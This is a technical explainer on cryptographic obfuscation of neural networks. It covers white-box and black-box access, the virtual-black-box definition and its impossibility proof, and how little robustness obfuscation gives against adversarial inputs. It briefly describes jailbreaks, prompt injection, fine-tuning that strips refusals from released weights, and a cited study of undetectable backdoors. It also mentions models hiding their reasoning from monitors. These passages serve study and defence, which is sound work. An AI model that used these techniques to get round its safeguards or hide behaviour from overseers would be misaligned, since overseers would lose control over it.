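# Program obfuscation for neural networks: turning white-box access into black-box access, and how much robustness that gives

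## What are white-box and black-box access to a model, and what would obfuscation change?

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program so that it still does its job, but nobody who has the code can work out how. The new program must give the same outputs as the original and run at a comparable speed. Programmers have long done this informally, for instance by scrambling names and the order of steps in their code. Much of the theory comes from *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001). The paper's ideal is a "virtual black box", an obfuscated program whose code lets people efficiently compute only what they could also compute by running the original on inputs of their choice. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has found a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break the RSA cryptosystem,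 without revealing the factoring method.

A neural network is a program as well. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The layout of the layers is the network's architecture, and the numbers it multiplies and adds, which come out of training on data, are its weights. Someone who has both has the whole model and can run it, study it and alter it. To obfuscate a network would be to hand over something that runs and gives the right answers, but from which the recipient learns no more than those answers. (Researchers also speak of obfuscation when a model disguises its own reasoning or internal activations from the people monitoring it, which is a separate subject.)

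### Levels of access

What an attacker can try depends on how much of the model they can access. This section uses the categories of access from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for language models.

With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights. They can watch the internal states as the model runs and compute gradients, which measure how quickly an output rises or falls as each number in the input changes. The attacker can use a gradient to work out which way to change every part of the input at once.

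With black-box access, also known as query or oracle access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Some models return a score for every possible answer, while others return only the final answer, which gives the attacker less information. Suppose a model labels photographs of road signs and gives one photograph a score of 0.93 for "stop" and 0.04 for "speed limit". If the attacker alters the photograph slightly and the "stop" score falls to 0.91, they know the change helped and can build on it. If the model returned only the final answer, the attacker would see "stop" both times and learn only that the change was not enough.

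*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which is about auditors rather than attackers, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

Sources define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access to scores as "grey-box", a middle category that also includes access to some internal states and the ability to retrain the model on one's own data. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines the terms by what the attacker knows, and its white-box attacker knows even the training data. Below, white-box access means having the architecture and weights, and black-box access means being able to query the model, with or without seeing scores, depending on the case.

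*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) proposes "de facto white-box" access, an arrangement between black-box and white-box access. An outsider can indirectly run any procedure on the model, including computing gradients, but cannot copy its parameters. Obfuscation aims to do the reverse by giving the recipient a program they can copy freely while hiding everything inside it.

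Each of these levels of access includes the ones below it. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, anyone with the weights can calculate the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the answer. No obfuscator can limit an attacker to less than black-box access, because an obfuscated model is useless to its recipient unless they can run it, and running it is black-box access.

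### Attacks on inputs and attacks on weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. For a classifier f and an input x that it labels correctly, an adversarial example is a nearby input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The first condition is that no single number in the input (the brightness of one pixel, say) changes by more than a small amount ε. Closeness can be measured in other ways, and some attacks alter the physical object rather than its digital image. NIST describes one in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a classifier.

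For language models, the corresponding worry is the jailbreak, an input that makes the model give an answer its safeguards should refuse. Small distances matter much less here, because a jailbreak can be any text. In an example from NIST, a chatbot censors a forbidden word when it is written plainly, but gives the harmful information when a user draws the word with typed characters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. An attacker can deliver either kind of malicious input without seeing the model's weights, though access to the weights may matter for finding one that works.

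Fine-tuning is different because it changes the model's weights, by training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. Developers use it to specialise a model and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove those refusals, which is one reason releasing plain weights is such a large step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people can use, modify and share such models without limitation, and that none of the methods developers rely on for closed models, such as content classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies, gives reliable assurance once the weights are out. An ideal obfuscator should help a great deal against such tampering, since it would leave the recipient with nothing meaningful to adjust.

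### What cryptographers mean by "cannot"

So far "cannot get at anything inside" has been loose talk. Cryptographers make it precise with a few standard notions.

They usually describe the program as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input and output bits. Any computation on fixed-length inputs can be written as such a circuit, including a neural network's arithmetic once the precision of its numbers is fixed.

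The attacker can be any efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in probabilistic polynomial time. Such an algorithm may make random choices, and the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n measures the size of the problem (the length of a secret key, for instance). It may take n² or n¹⁰ steps, but not 2ⁿ. A security claim against this attacker covers every efficient method, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

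Such an attacker may still succeed by luck, so the claim has to allow for a small chance of success. Cryptographers require this chance to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial. Barak and colleagues define a function μ as negligible if, for any positive polynomial p, μ(n) < 1/p(n) for all large enough n. An efficient attacker can then repeat the attempt as often as time allows and still have only a negligible chance of success. For example, one guess at a random key of n bits succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and n³ different guesses succeed with probability n³/2ⁿ. For a 128-bit key, that is about two million guesses and a chance of roughly 6 in 10³³. If each attempt instead succeeded with probability 1/n², which is not negligible, some 16,000 attempts would be enough to expect a success.

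Defences in machine learning rarely come with a guarantee like this. NIST describes most of them as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome a defence in 24 hours, nobody should credit it with security in the complexity-theoretic sense. Obfuscation is appealing partly because it might bring that stronger kind of guarantee to neural networks. Its security would also not depend on keeping the method secret. The definition by Barak and colleagues fixes the obfuscator before the attacker, so the attacker may know exactly how the obfuscator works, and only the particular program that went into it stays hidden.

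Because the guarantee is stated in terms of polynomials, it describes only what happens as n grows. A developer cannot tell from it alone how large n must be for a given model, or how slowly the obfuscated version will then run.

### The proposal

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) propose obfuscating neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, a paper mainly about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the input sets off. They explain that an honest developer would want to obfuscate a model before releasing it because this downgrades an adversary from white-box access to what is "roughly speaking" black-box access. They consider this protection significant but say it does not remove every vulnerability.

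Their example is a company with a flagship language model. Such companies often keep the architecture and weights secret and let customers send queries to a server. This protects the company's investment, but the company must supply the computing power for every answer. If it could obfuscate the model, it could give customers the whole obfuscated program to run on their own hardware, at their own expense. They would learn nothing from the program that they couldn't learn by querying the server. A competitor could not extract the architecture or reuse part of the network as a starting point for another task.

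Kalavasis and colleagues cite Microsoft Office as a precedent, because Microsoft distributes it as machine code without the source. They describe machine code as being as inscrutable as query access, but this overstates the protection, since skilled people routinely reverse-engineer compiled programs. They themselves class the practice as heuristic obfuscation, meaning that it has no proof of security. Engineers have also worked on scrambling the weights of language models that run on users' own devices. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines schemes of this kind that rely on protected hardware to undo the scrambling. Kalavasis and colleagues instead consider obfuscation with a cryptographic guarantee, applied to the network after it has been converted into a Boolean circuit.

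Obfuscation gives the customer roughly black-box access, but the grade of that access depends on which steps the developer puts inside the obfuscated program. If the program outputs scores, the customer can read them. In the procedure that Kalavasis and colleagues describe for a yes-or-no classifier, the obfuscated network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a separate step outside it rounds that number to a verdict. Anyone holding the program could skip the rounding and read the number. A developer who wanted to reveal only verdicts would have to put the rounding inside the obfuscated program.

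### Secrecy, privacy and robustness

Protecting a model can mean keeping its weights secret, keeping its training data private, or making it robust, so that malicious inputs do not cause wrong or forbidden outputs. Discussions often conflate these goals, but a model can meet one without meeting the others. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on the model's secrets and attacks on its training data as two kinds of privacy compromise. It classifies adversarial examples as integrity violations, and for generative models it adds a category for misuse, which includes jailbreaks.

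Achieving one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the others. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence what a model reveals. This protects the data, but NIST notes that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, in which an attacker rebuilds a model from its answers. Obfuscation hides the weights, but Kalavasis and colleagues concede that it does not in itself stop privacy attacks that work through inputs and outputs. One such attack is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Even if obfuscation hid the weights perfectly, the model would be as vulnerable to this attack as any model on a server.

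The rest of this report is mainly about robustness, the goal for which the case for obfuscation is least direct. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the benefits of obfuscation almost entirely in terms of intellectual property and privacy. They also remark that white-box access lets an adversary use gradient-based optimisation, which makes attacks powerful and much less computationally demanding. The argument for robustness must rest on that remark. Some attacks need the weights, and obfuscation would take the weights away, so those attacks would fail or at least require more computation. How much robustness this gives depends on how many attacks need the weights.

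An obfuscator must preserve the function that a program computes, up to rounding in the case of a neural network, so it also preserves nearly all of the model's mistakes. If a sticker on a stop sign makes the original model misclassify the sign, it will almost always fool the obfuscated copy too. Similarly, a jailbreak that works on the company's server should work on the copy that a customer runs at home. Obfuscation can still make such inputs harder to find.

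## What does a virtual black box promise?

How much harder obfuscation makes an attack depends on what the obfuscated program reveals beyond its answers. A virtual black box reveals nothing more. Barak and colleagues formalized this idea, so that people can prove or disprove that a particular obfuscator meets the definition. They give one version for programs that accept inputs of any length and another for Boolean circuits. The circuit version suits a neural network with a fixed input size.

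### The definition

An obfuscator O takes a circuit C and outputs another circuit, O(C). It may make random choices, so two runs on the same circuit can give different results. O is an obfuscator for a collection F of circuits if it meets three conditions:

1. Functionality: for every circuit C in F, O(C) computes the same function as C.
2. Polynomial slowdown: there is a polynomial p such that |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for every C in F, where |C| is the size of C.
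3. Virtual black box: for every efficient attacker A there are an efficient simulator S and a negligible function μ such that, for every C in F,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ μ(|C|).

The second condition limits running time as well as size, because a circuit's evaluation time depends on its size. Barak and colleagues point out that without this limit, a complete table of the circuit's answers would be a valid obfuscation, as long as the simulator also had time to fill it in. For a classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images with 256 shades of grey, the table would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows.

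In the third condition, A(O(C)) is the attacker's output after reading the obfuscated circuit, a single bit that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Pr is the probability of a "yes" over the random choices of the obfuscator and the attacker. The simulator S never sees a circuit. It has only black-box access to C, written S^C, and the input 1^|C|, a string of |C| ones that gives S the circuit's size and allows it a running time polynomial in that size. The inequality requires S to answer "yes" almost exactly as often as A does.

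The order of the quantifiers lets S depend on A but requires the same S to work for every circuit in F. In many proofs, S contains a copy of A and runs it on a fake obfuscated program. Since S is given |C|, an obfuscator does not have to hide the size of the original circuit. A developer who wanted to keep a network's size secret would have to pad the circuit before obfuscating it.

### Four strengths of the requirement

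One bit seems very little for an attacker who has the whole program. Barak and colleagues list four versions of the requirement, from strongest to weakest, which the examples here apply to a neural network.

| Version | What the simulator must match | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable output | Anything the attacker outputs, so closely that no efficient test can tell the difference | A complete working copy of the network |
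| Satisfying a relation | The attacker's chance of producing something that stands in a given relation to the program | Any program that agrees with the network on most inputs |
| Computing a function | The attacker's chance of producing one particular value that the program determines | The network's first hundred weights |
| Computing one bit | The attacker's chance of getting one yes-or-no property right | Whether the first weight is positive |

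The first two versions fail in general because an attacker who holds O(C) can output O(C) itself, which is a program that agrees with C on every input. The simulator would have to write such a program using only queries, which is infeasible for some functions. For example, the outputs of a pseudorandom function look random to every efficient algorithm that lacks the key, so seeing a million of them does not help to predict the next one. The requirement therefore fails even when the attacker has understood nothing about the program. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, proved that an obfuscator can meet essentially the strongest version only for functions that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly from queries, which leaves nothing to hide from anyone with query access.

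Barak and colleagues used the one-bit version because they were proving a negative result. They showed that no obfuscator can meet it for every program, which rules out the stronger versions too. They considered it too weak to support the wide range of applications people had hoped for, but cryptographers still use it. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026) defines obfuscation of password checks with a one-bit attacker, though both the attacker and the simulator are quantum algorithms.

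### A password example

A small program in the paper by Barak and colleagues illustrates the value of the promise. It contains a password α and a secret message β, each k bits long. On input x, it outputs β if x = α, and k zeros otherwise.

Suppose k = 128 and the developer chose α at random. Anyone with the plain code can read both secrets, but someone with only black-box access has to guess α. After 2³⁰ (about a billion) different queries, the chance of having found α is 2³⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁰.

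A virtual black box must keep the chance of recovering the password α about as low for someone who holds the code as for someone who can only query the program. The definition covers single bits, not whole passwords, so this needs a short argument. Suppose an attacker can recover α from the obfuscated program with probability p. They can check any candidate by running the program on it (as long as β is not all zeros). They can then guess the first bit of α by using the first bit of a candidate that passes, or tossing a coin if none does. This guess is right with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2. A simulator with 2³⁰ queries can get the bit right with probability at most 1/2 + 2⁻⁹⁸. The definition allows these two probabilities to differ by at most μ, so p is at most 2⁻⁹⁷ + 2μ.

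A guarantee stated in terms of polynomials, like this one, gives no figure for μ at 128 bits. Wee also gives a version with explicit numbers, in which every attacker of size s must have a simulator of size K that comes within ε of it. A developer would need that kind of guarantee to promise a particular figure.

Obfuscation gives a weak password little protection. If α is one of a million common passwords, an attacker can find it within a million queries, with or without obfuscation. As Wee puts it, the guarantee is that an attacker who sees the protected password cannot do much better than a dictionary attack, which means trying likely passwords one after another.

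The function the program computes also matters. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) describes a document behind five passwords, each of which an attacker has narrowed down to 10,000 possibilities. If the program confirms each password separately, the attacker needs at most 50,000 tries. If it confirms only the complete set, there are 10²⁰ combinations to try. Both programs could be perfect virtual black boxes, but the first program's answers reveal far more.

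### Programs that researchers can obfuscate

Lynn and colleagues observed that a common way of storing passwords is already a virtual black box in the "random oracle model", an idealised setting where everyone, including the attacker, can query a public function R whose outputs are random. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function instead. The obfuscator computes r = R(α), which is twice as long as the password α, and puts only r into the program. Given x, the program checks whether R(x) = r. For 128-bit passwords, the chance that even one wrong password would pass is below 2⁻¹²⁸.

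The simulator in the proof picks a random string r, puts it into a fake program and runs the attacker on that program. When the attacker asks for R(q), the simulator submits q to the real password check. If the check accepts q, the simulator replies with r; otherwise, it replies with a new random string. Everything the attacker sees has exactly the same probabilities as in a real attack, so the gap between attacker and simulator is zero.

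To hide a message β as well, the obfuscator draws a random string ψ and splits R(ψ, α) into two parts. The program stores ψ and the first part, along with β masked with the second part. Only someone who knows α can compute the second part and unmask β. Without the random ψ, two programs with the same password would also store the same r, so anyone who compared them could tell that the passwords matched.

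Wee replaced the random oracle with a very strong assumption about one-way permutations, which rearrange all n-bit strings in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The assumption is that some such permutation cannot be reversed by any polynomial-size circuit on more than polynomially many of the 2ⁿ strings, so an attacker can hardly improve on brute force. Wee had no strong intuition about whether such a permutation exists, but showed that constructions of this type need a similar assumption. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker, because the simulator may have to grow as the permitted gap shrinks.

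Password checks belong to a larger class called evasive functions. For any input fixed in advance, a randomly chosen function from an evasive family outputs 0 with overwhelming probability. In *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (2014), Barak, Bitansky and colleagues constructed obfuscators for programs that test whether a polynomial equals zero modulo a large prime, using new assumptions about an algebraic tool called multilinear maps. They also proved that some families of evasive circuits have no obfuscator that meets the definition for every member.

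*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) covers a much broader class of programs under a more standard assumption. Each program outputs 1 if f(x) equals a target y, and 0 otherwise, where f can be any efficient function. The assumption, learning with errors (LWE), is roughly that it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when each contains a small random error. The guarantee is an average over random choices of f and y, and it holds only if y remains hard to guess for someone who knows f. Under similar conditions, according to *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (2026), a simulator needs no queries, only the circuit's size and the lengths of its inputs and outputs.

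Wichs and Zirdelis point out that a program can be useful to some people even if others can find only inputs on which it outputs 0. Someone who has the password can use the program, while the guarantee protects it from everyone else.

Researchers use such obfuscators as components. In *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, Stambler (2026) builds a memory from which the holder can retrieve only one of two messages. Part of it is an obfuscated conjunction, a program that checks whether certain bits of the input have certain hidden values. The security definition allows the attacker some side information and gives the simulator the same information. This is more realistic for attacks on models, since an attacker will often know something about a model's architecture or training data.

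The function f in a compute-and-compare program could be a neural network, but the target y would have to be hard to guess. A classifier's label is easy to guess, because one label out of 1,000 carries at most ten bits of uncertainty and ordinary photographs often produce it. The guarantee therefore does not cover an ordinary image classifier. A chatbot is not an evasive function either, because it gives a useful answer to almost any input.

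### The limit on robustness

For robustness, the functionality condition alone sets a limit. Let f be a model, and suppose that a query attack finds an adversarial example for it with probability p, using q queries. Someone who has downloaded O(f) can run the same attack without changing a step. Each time the attack calls for a query x, they run O(f) on x and pass back the result. Since O(f)(x) = f(x) for every x, the attack receives the same answers as it would from f and succeeds with the same probability p. Therefore

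(best success rate against O(f)) ≥ (best success rate against f using q queries),

provided the attacker can afford to run O(f) q times. By the slowdown condition, this costs at most polynomially more than running f. If an attack takes 10,000 queries and the obfuscated model needs a full second for each answer, the attack takes less than three hours.

The argument does not depend on how O hides the program, so it applies to every obfuscator, however secure. Some constructions, including Wee's, preserve the function only with probability 1 − δ over the obfuscator's random choices, where δ is negligible. With these, the attack's success rate falls by at most δ. An obfuscated model is therefore at most as robust as the original behind a query interface that returns the same outputs.

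*Towards a Theory of Special-purpose Program Obfuscation* (Asghar, Galbraith and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about secrets in general. No obfuscation can protect a secret that people can learn by running the program. One example is a program that reports whether a number x is below a secret threshold. Anyone can find a 128-bit threshold in 128 queries by halving the remaining range each time. Under the definition by Barak and colleagues, this program is trivially obfuscatable, because the simulator can find the threshold too. Asghar and colleagues classify the threshold as impossible to protect, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. Similarly, a model can be a flawless virtual black box even if an attacker can fool it with a few thousand queries.

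### Why the one-bit promise may fall short of the limit

An obfuscated model could also be less robust than the original is behind a query interface. The one-bit version of the virtual-black-box condition does not directly exclude this. The attacker wants any x′ that is close to x and has f(x′) ≠ f(x). This is a relation between x′ and the model, and usually many inputs satisfy it.

The password argument worked because there is only one password, so its first bit is a fixed property of the program. Adversarial examples have no such fixed first bit, because different runs of an attack can find different examples. Simulating the attacker's output one bit at a time does not work either. Suppose the attacker outputs 00 half the time and 11 the other half, and both are valid adversarial examples. The simulators for the first and second bits each only have to produce 0 and 1 equally often. If they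 run separately, half of their combined outputs are 01 or 10, which may not be adversarial. Having the attacker output 1 whenever it finds an adversarial example does not help, because a simulator can output 1 equally often without finding one.

*Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* gives evidence that this gap is real. In its motivating example, a software publisher discovers a flaw triggered by certain rare inputs and sends out a patch that recognises and blocks them. Many computers will not install the patch for months, so anyone who can extract a bad input from it can attack them in the meantime. The publisher needs an "input-hiding" obfuscator, which makes it infeasible to find any input on which the patch outputs 1. Under an assumption about obfuscating another kind of function, the paper constructs an obfuscation that hides every yes-or-no property of the circuit but is not input-hiding.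 However, if a circuit accepts only polynomially many inputs, as a password check does, hiding every such property also hides those inputs.

Adversarial examples are usually very numerous. If a model misclassifies an image by a wide margin, it also misclassifies most copies of that image in which a few pixels differ by one shade, and the number of such copies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Models are not evasive functions, so the result does not apply to them directly, but the same obstacle hinders a proof.

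A definition could address adversarial examples directly by requiring that whenever an efficient attacker finds them using O(f), some efficient algorithm finds them about as often using only queries. The copying argument against the relation version does not apply here, because O(f) is not itself an adversarial example. Asghar and colleagues propose a related definition, in which the developer specifies an asset to protect and a test that recognises it. An obfuscator is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing something that passes the test. For adversarial examples the test would be easy to write, since it only has to measure the distance from x and run the model. But no obfuscator could meet this standard for a model that query attacks can already fool, so the definition has to include the comparison with queries.

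A developer who wants a guarantee about adversarial examples needs a proof for that task in particular, even under a stronger general definition of obfuscation. *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) considers programs that nobody can learn from queries, even approximately. It shows that for every family of such programs there is some security task, though a contrived one, that is safe when the attacker has black-box access and unsafe when the attacker has the obfuscated code. This is true under any definition of obfuscation.

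## Why can no obfuscator keep that promise for every program?

In 2001, Barak and colleagues ruled out even the one-bit version of the promise by constructing programs that contain a secret. Anyone who has working code for such a program can extract the secret, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code, but someone who can only send queries has almost no chance of finding it.

### Two programs that share a secret

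The proof starts from the earlier password program, here called C, with the password α and the message β chosen at random. A second program, D, contains the same two strings but takes a program as input. D runs that program on α and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker receives obfuscated versions of C and D and runs D on C, without needing to understand either program. Obfuscation preserves what each program computes, so the obfuscated C still returns β on input α, and D outputs 1.

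If we replace C with Z, a program of the same size that outputs zeros on every input, then D outputs 0 unless β is all zeros, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The attacker can therefore tell C from Z almost every time.

Someone with only black-box access cannot tell C from Z until they see a nonzero answer. If they query C, they see zeros unless they guess α. They can also send D any program they write, but a program written without knowledge of α and β maps α to β with probability 2⁻ᵏ. They cannot send C itself, because they do not have its code. As in the password example, 2³⁰ queries with k = 128 give them only about a 2⁻⁹⁸ chance of seeing a nonzero answer.

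This contradicts the definition. The attacker answers "yes" with probability 1 when the first program is C and 2⁻¹²⁸ when it is Z. The simulator has to come within μ of the attacker in both cases, but its own two probabilities differ by at most about 2⁻⁹⁸. So

1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ ≤ 2μ + 2⁻⁹⁸,

which makes μ almost 1/2, when it should be negligible.

Barak and colleagues trace all their impossibility proofs to one difference between a program and a black box. A program is a short description of a function, and other programs can take that description as input. A black box returns only one answer at a time, and nobody could collect all 2¹²⁸ answers and give them to D. The difference disappears only for functions that can be learned exactly from queries.

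### Joining the two into one

So far the argument rules out only obfuscators that stay secure when an attacker holds two related programs. To extend it to a single program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a program F with one extra input bit. F behaves like C when the bit is 0 and like D when it is 1. Anyone with an obfuscated F can fix the bit at each value to get working copies of C and D, then run the copy of D on the copy of C. Querying F is the same as querying C and D separately, so combining them doesn't help someone who has only black-box access.

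This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length. The proof is harder for circuits because they have a fixed number of input bits. The attacker's copy of C is the whole obfuscated F with one bit fixed, so it is as large as F. If D accepts a million bits, F has more than a million input wires, and describing F takes more than that many bits. The copy of C is then too long to feed to D, and enlarging D does not help because F grows with it.

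The solution is to let the attacker present the circuit to D one gate at a time. D must not reveal the intermediate values, or someone with only queries could use them to work out α. So Barak and colleagues put an encryption key inside D and redesign it to offer three operations:

- It outputs an encryption of any requested bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and outputs an encryption of the result.
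- Given k encrypted bits, it outputs α if they decrypt to β.

The attacker asks D for encryptions of all the bits of α and then works through the copy of C gate by gate. For an AND gate, they send D the two encrypted input bits and the instruction "AND", and get back the encrypted result without learning what it is. After the last gate they have an encryption of C(α), which is β. They submit it, and D replies with α. They then run the copy of C on α. A nonzero output confirms that the program is C, because Z would output zeros on anything D returned.

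Short queries solve the size problem. In the paper's example encryption scheme, an encrypted bit consists of a random string and one masked bit. With 128-bit random strings, a gate query takes about 262 bits: 129 for each of the two encrypted bits and four for the gate's truth table. A circuit with a billion gates needs a billion queries, each still about 262 bits long.

Someone with black-box access can use the same three operations. If they can write a circuit, they can evaluate it on the encrypted α, but the result stays encrypted, and they have almost no chance of producing β. Because the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm could detect the change if D returned encryptions of 0 instead of its real encrypted answers, and encryptions of 0 contain no information about α.

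Encryption of this kind exists if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all cryptography depends on the unproven assumption that they exist, but Barak and colleagues don't need it to rule out efficient obfuscators for all circuits. Such an obfuscator, applied to password programs, would itself give a one-way function, because obfuscating the program would be easy and recovering what is inside would be hard. So if the obfuscator existed, one-way functions would too, and the counterexample would work against it.

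### Why a better obfuscator does not help

In a stronger version of the construction, the attacker recovers the entire original source code. Barak and colleagues add a component that, on input α, outputs a further secret γ and the full code of D, including its key. The attacker finds α as before, then inputs it to get everything else. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the program they hold. Someone who can only query the program cannot distinguish γ from random bits.

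The attack works on every circuit that computes the function, and an obfuscator's output must compute the function, so unlimited computing time doesn't help the obfuscator. The result holds even if the obfuscator only has to succeed on a non-negligible fraction of the family, or only has to hide one particular bit from one attacker known in advance.

*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) showed that obfuscation remains impossible in general even when the obfuscated program is a quantum state, if learning with errors is hard for quantum computers.

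Withholding the code would help. Barak and colleagues describe an imaginary public oracle that issues a random label for any program and later runs the program for whoever presents the label. An obfuscated program then consists of a label and a call to the oracle, and efficient circuit obfuscators exist in this setting. The gate-by-gate attack fails at the gate that calls the oracle because that gate is too large for D to evaluate. In practice, this oracle would amount to a trusted server or sealed hardware, so the developer would not be handing over a self-contained program.

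### Obfuscators that make mistakes

A developer might accept an obfuscated network that is occasionally wrong, especially since converting a network into a circuit already involves some rounding. Barak and colleagues also consider approximate obfuscators. For every input, the obfuscated program must agree with the original with probability at least 1 − ε over the obfuscator's random choices.

The attack above can fail against such a program. The encrypted bits that the attacker sends to D depend on the gates in the copy of C, so an obfuscator could build in errors at exactly the queries that this copy produces. To prevent this, Barak and colleagues modify D so that the attacker adds a fresh random string to each gate query and gets back a freshly randomised encryption. Each query then depends on the circuit only through the two hidden bits and the gate type, which have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations,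 so the chance of a wrong answer to any one gate query is at most 64ε. If ε is one in a billion and the attack takes 10,000 gate queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is at most about 0.06%.

This notion of approximation is still strict, because the output for each input must be correct with high probability. For a classifier, a more natural requirement might be agreement on 99% of photographs. Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscators could exist if they only had to preserve a program's behaviour on most inputs from some distribution. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth later extended an impossibility result to obfuscated programs that agree with the original on only a significant fraction of inputs, so tolerating errors does not make a general-purpose obfuscator possible. Their proof uses a sturdier kind of unobfuscatable function, and their main result holds even if the obfuscator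 and the obfuscated program can consult a random oracle.

### Threshold circuits and neural networks

A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of rounds of weighted sums, whereas a general circuit can have any number of steps in sequence. One might therefore hope that such networks are too simple to contain a counterexample built out of encryption.

The relevant class of circuits is TC⁰, whose circuits are made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. As the input grows, the number of layers stays constant and the number of gates grows only polynomially. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) cites a result by Maass, Schnitger and Sontag that allows TC⁰ to be defined equivalently as the class of constant-depth neural networks with polynomial size and polynomially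 bounded weights.

Modern networks mostly use smoother units than threshold gates. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. But two of these can replace a threshold gate. If s is the weighted sum, t the threshold, and both are whole numbers, then

ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t)

equals 1 when s ≥ t and 0 when s < t. Anything a threshold circuit computes on bits, a ReLU network with the same number of hidden layers can therefore compute too.

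Barak and colleagues show that their counterexample fits inside TC⁰. Its most demanding parts are the encryption and the pseudorandom function that supplies its random bits. Naor and Reingold had already constructed pseudorandom functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute, assuming that it is hard to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4). If that assumption holds, then at some fixed depth no obfuscator can turn every network into a virtual black box. The theorem therefore still applies to an obfuscator built only for neural networks, as long as it is supposed to work for all of them.

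The theorem does not specify how many layers this takes, and it may not apply to very shallow networks. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) cite an efficient algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries, which leaves an obfuscator little to hide. They also prove that beyond some constant depth, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks from queries, even approximately. Their proof assumes either that learning with errors is hard or that the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, which is a standard assumption about powers in certain algebraic groups.

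A large quantum computer could factor Blum integers, so the original assumption may not last. However, the proof by Barak and colleagues needs only some pseudorandom function in TC⁰, and there are candidates based on lattice problems, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) reviews these candidates and adds a new function that threshold circuits can evaluate. The new function is a weak pseudorandom function, meaning that it is pseudorandom only on inputs chosen at random. The counterexample needs a function that stays pseudorandom on inputs the attacker chooses, so the counterexample would have to rely on the earlier lattice constructions.

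### Does the theorem apply to trained networks?

Barak and colleagues concluded that the virtual black box is "inherently flawed" as a goal for general-purpose obfuscators. But they called their counterexample somewhat contrived and stressed that programs might still be unintelligible in some other precise sense. They saw little hope in restricting obfuscators to computationally weak programs, because any class that can compute pseudorandom functions essentially contains the counterexample. They found it more promising to restrict a program's form or purpose.

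The theorem does not rule out obfuscating a given trained classifier. The attack would work only if the network contained something like D, with a hidden key, operations on encrypted bits and a secret that matches another part of the network. There is no obvious reason training on photographs would produce this.

For one fixed network, the definition requires almost nothing, because the simulator could have that network's weights written into it. The promise is meaningful only for a family of networks, such as all those that a certain training procedure might produce. The theorem covers families that include the counterexample, but a family of ordinary trained classifiers may well not include it.

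Contrived cases matter in practice because a useful program can contain a contrived part. Researchers can obfuscate some programs, such as password checks and, as the survey *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) notes, conjunctions. But Barak and colleagues show how to modify any secure digital signature scheme so that obfuscation cannot protect its key. Each signature also includes an output of the unobfuscatable function and a copy of the signing key masked with γ. The signatures alone are as secure as before, because γ looks random. Anyone who has a program that signs, however obfuscated, can recover γ and unmask the key. Someone could hide the same machinery in an image classifier, on inputs that no photograph would match. A guarantee for "ordinary" networks would need a definition of ordinary that excludes such networks.

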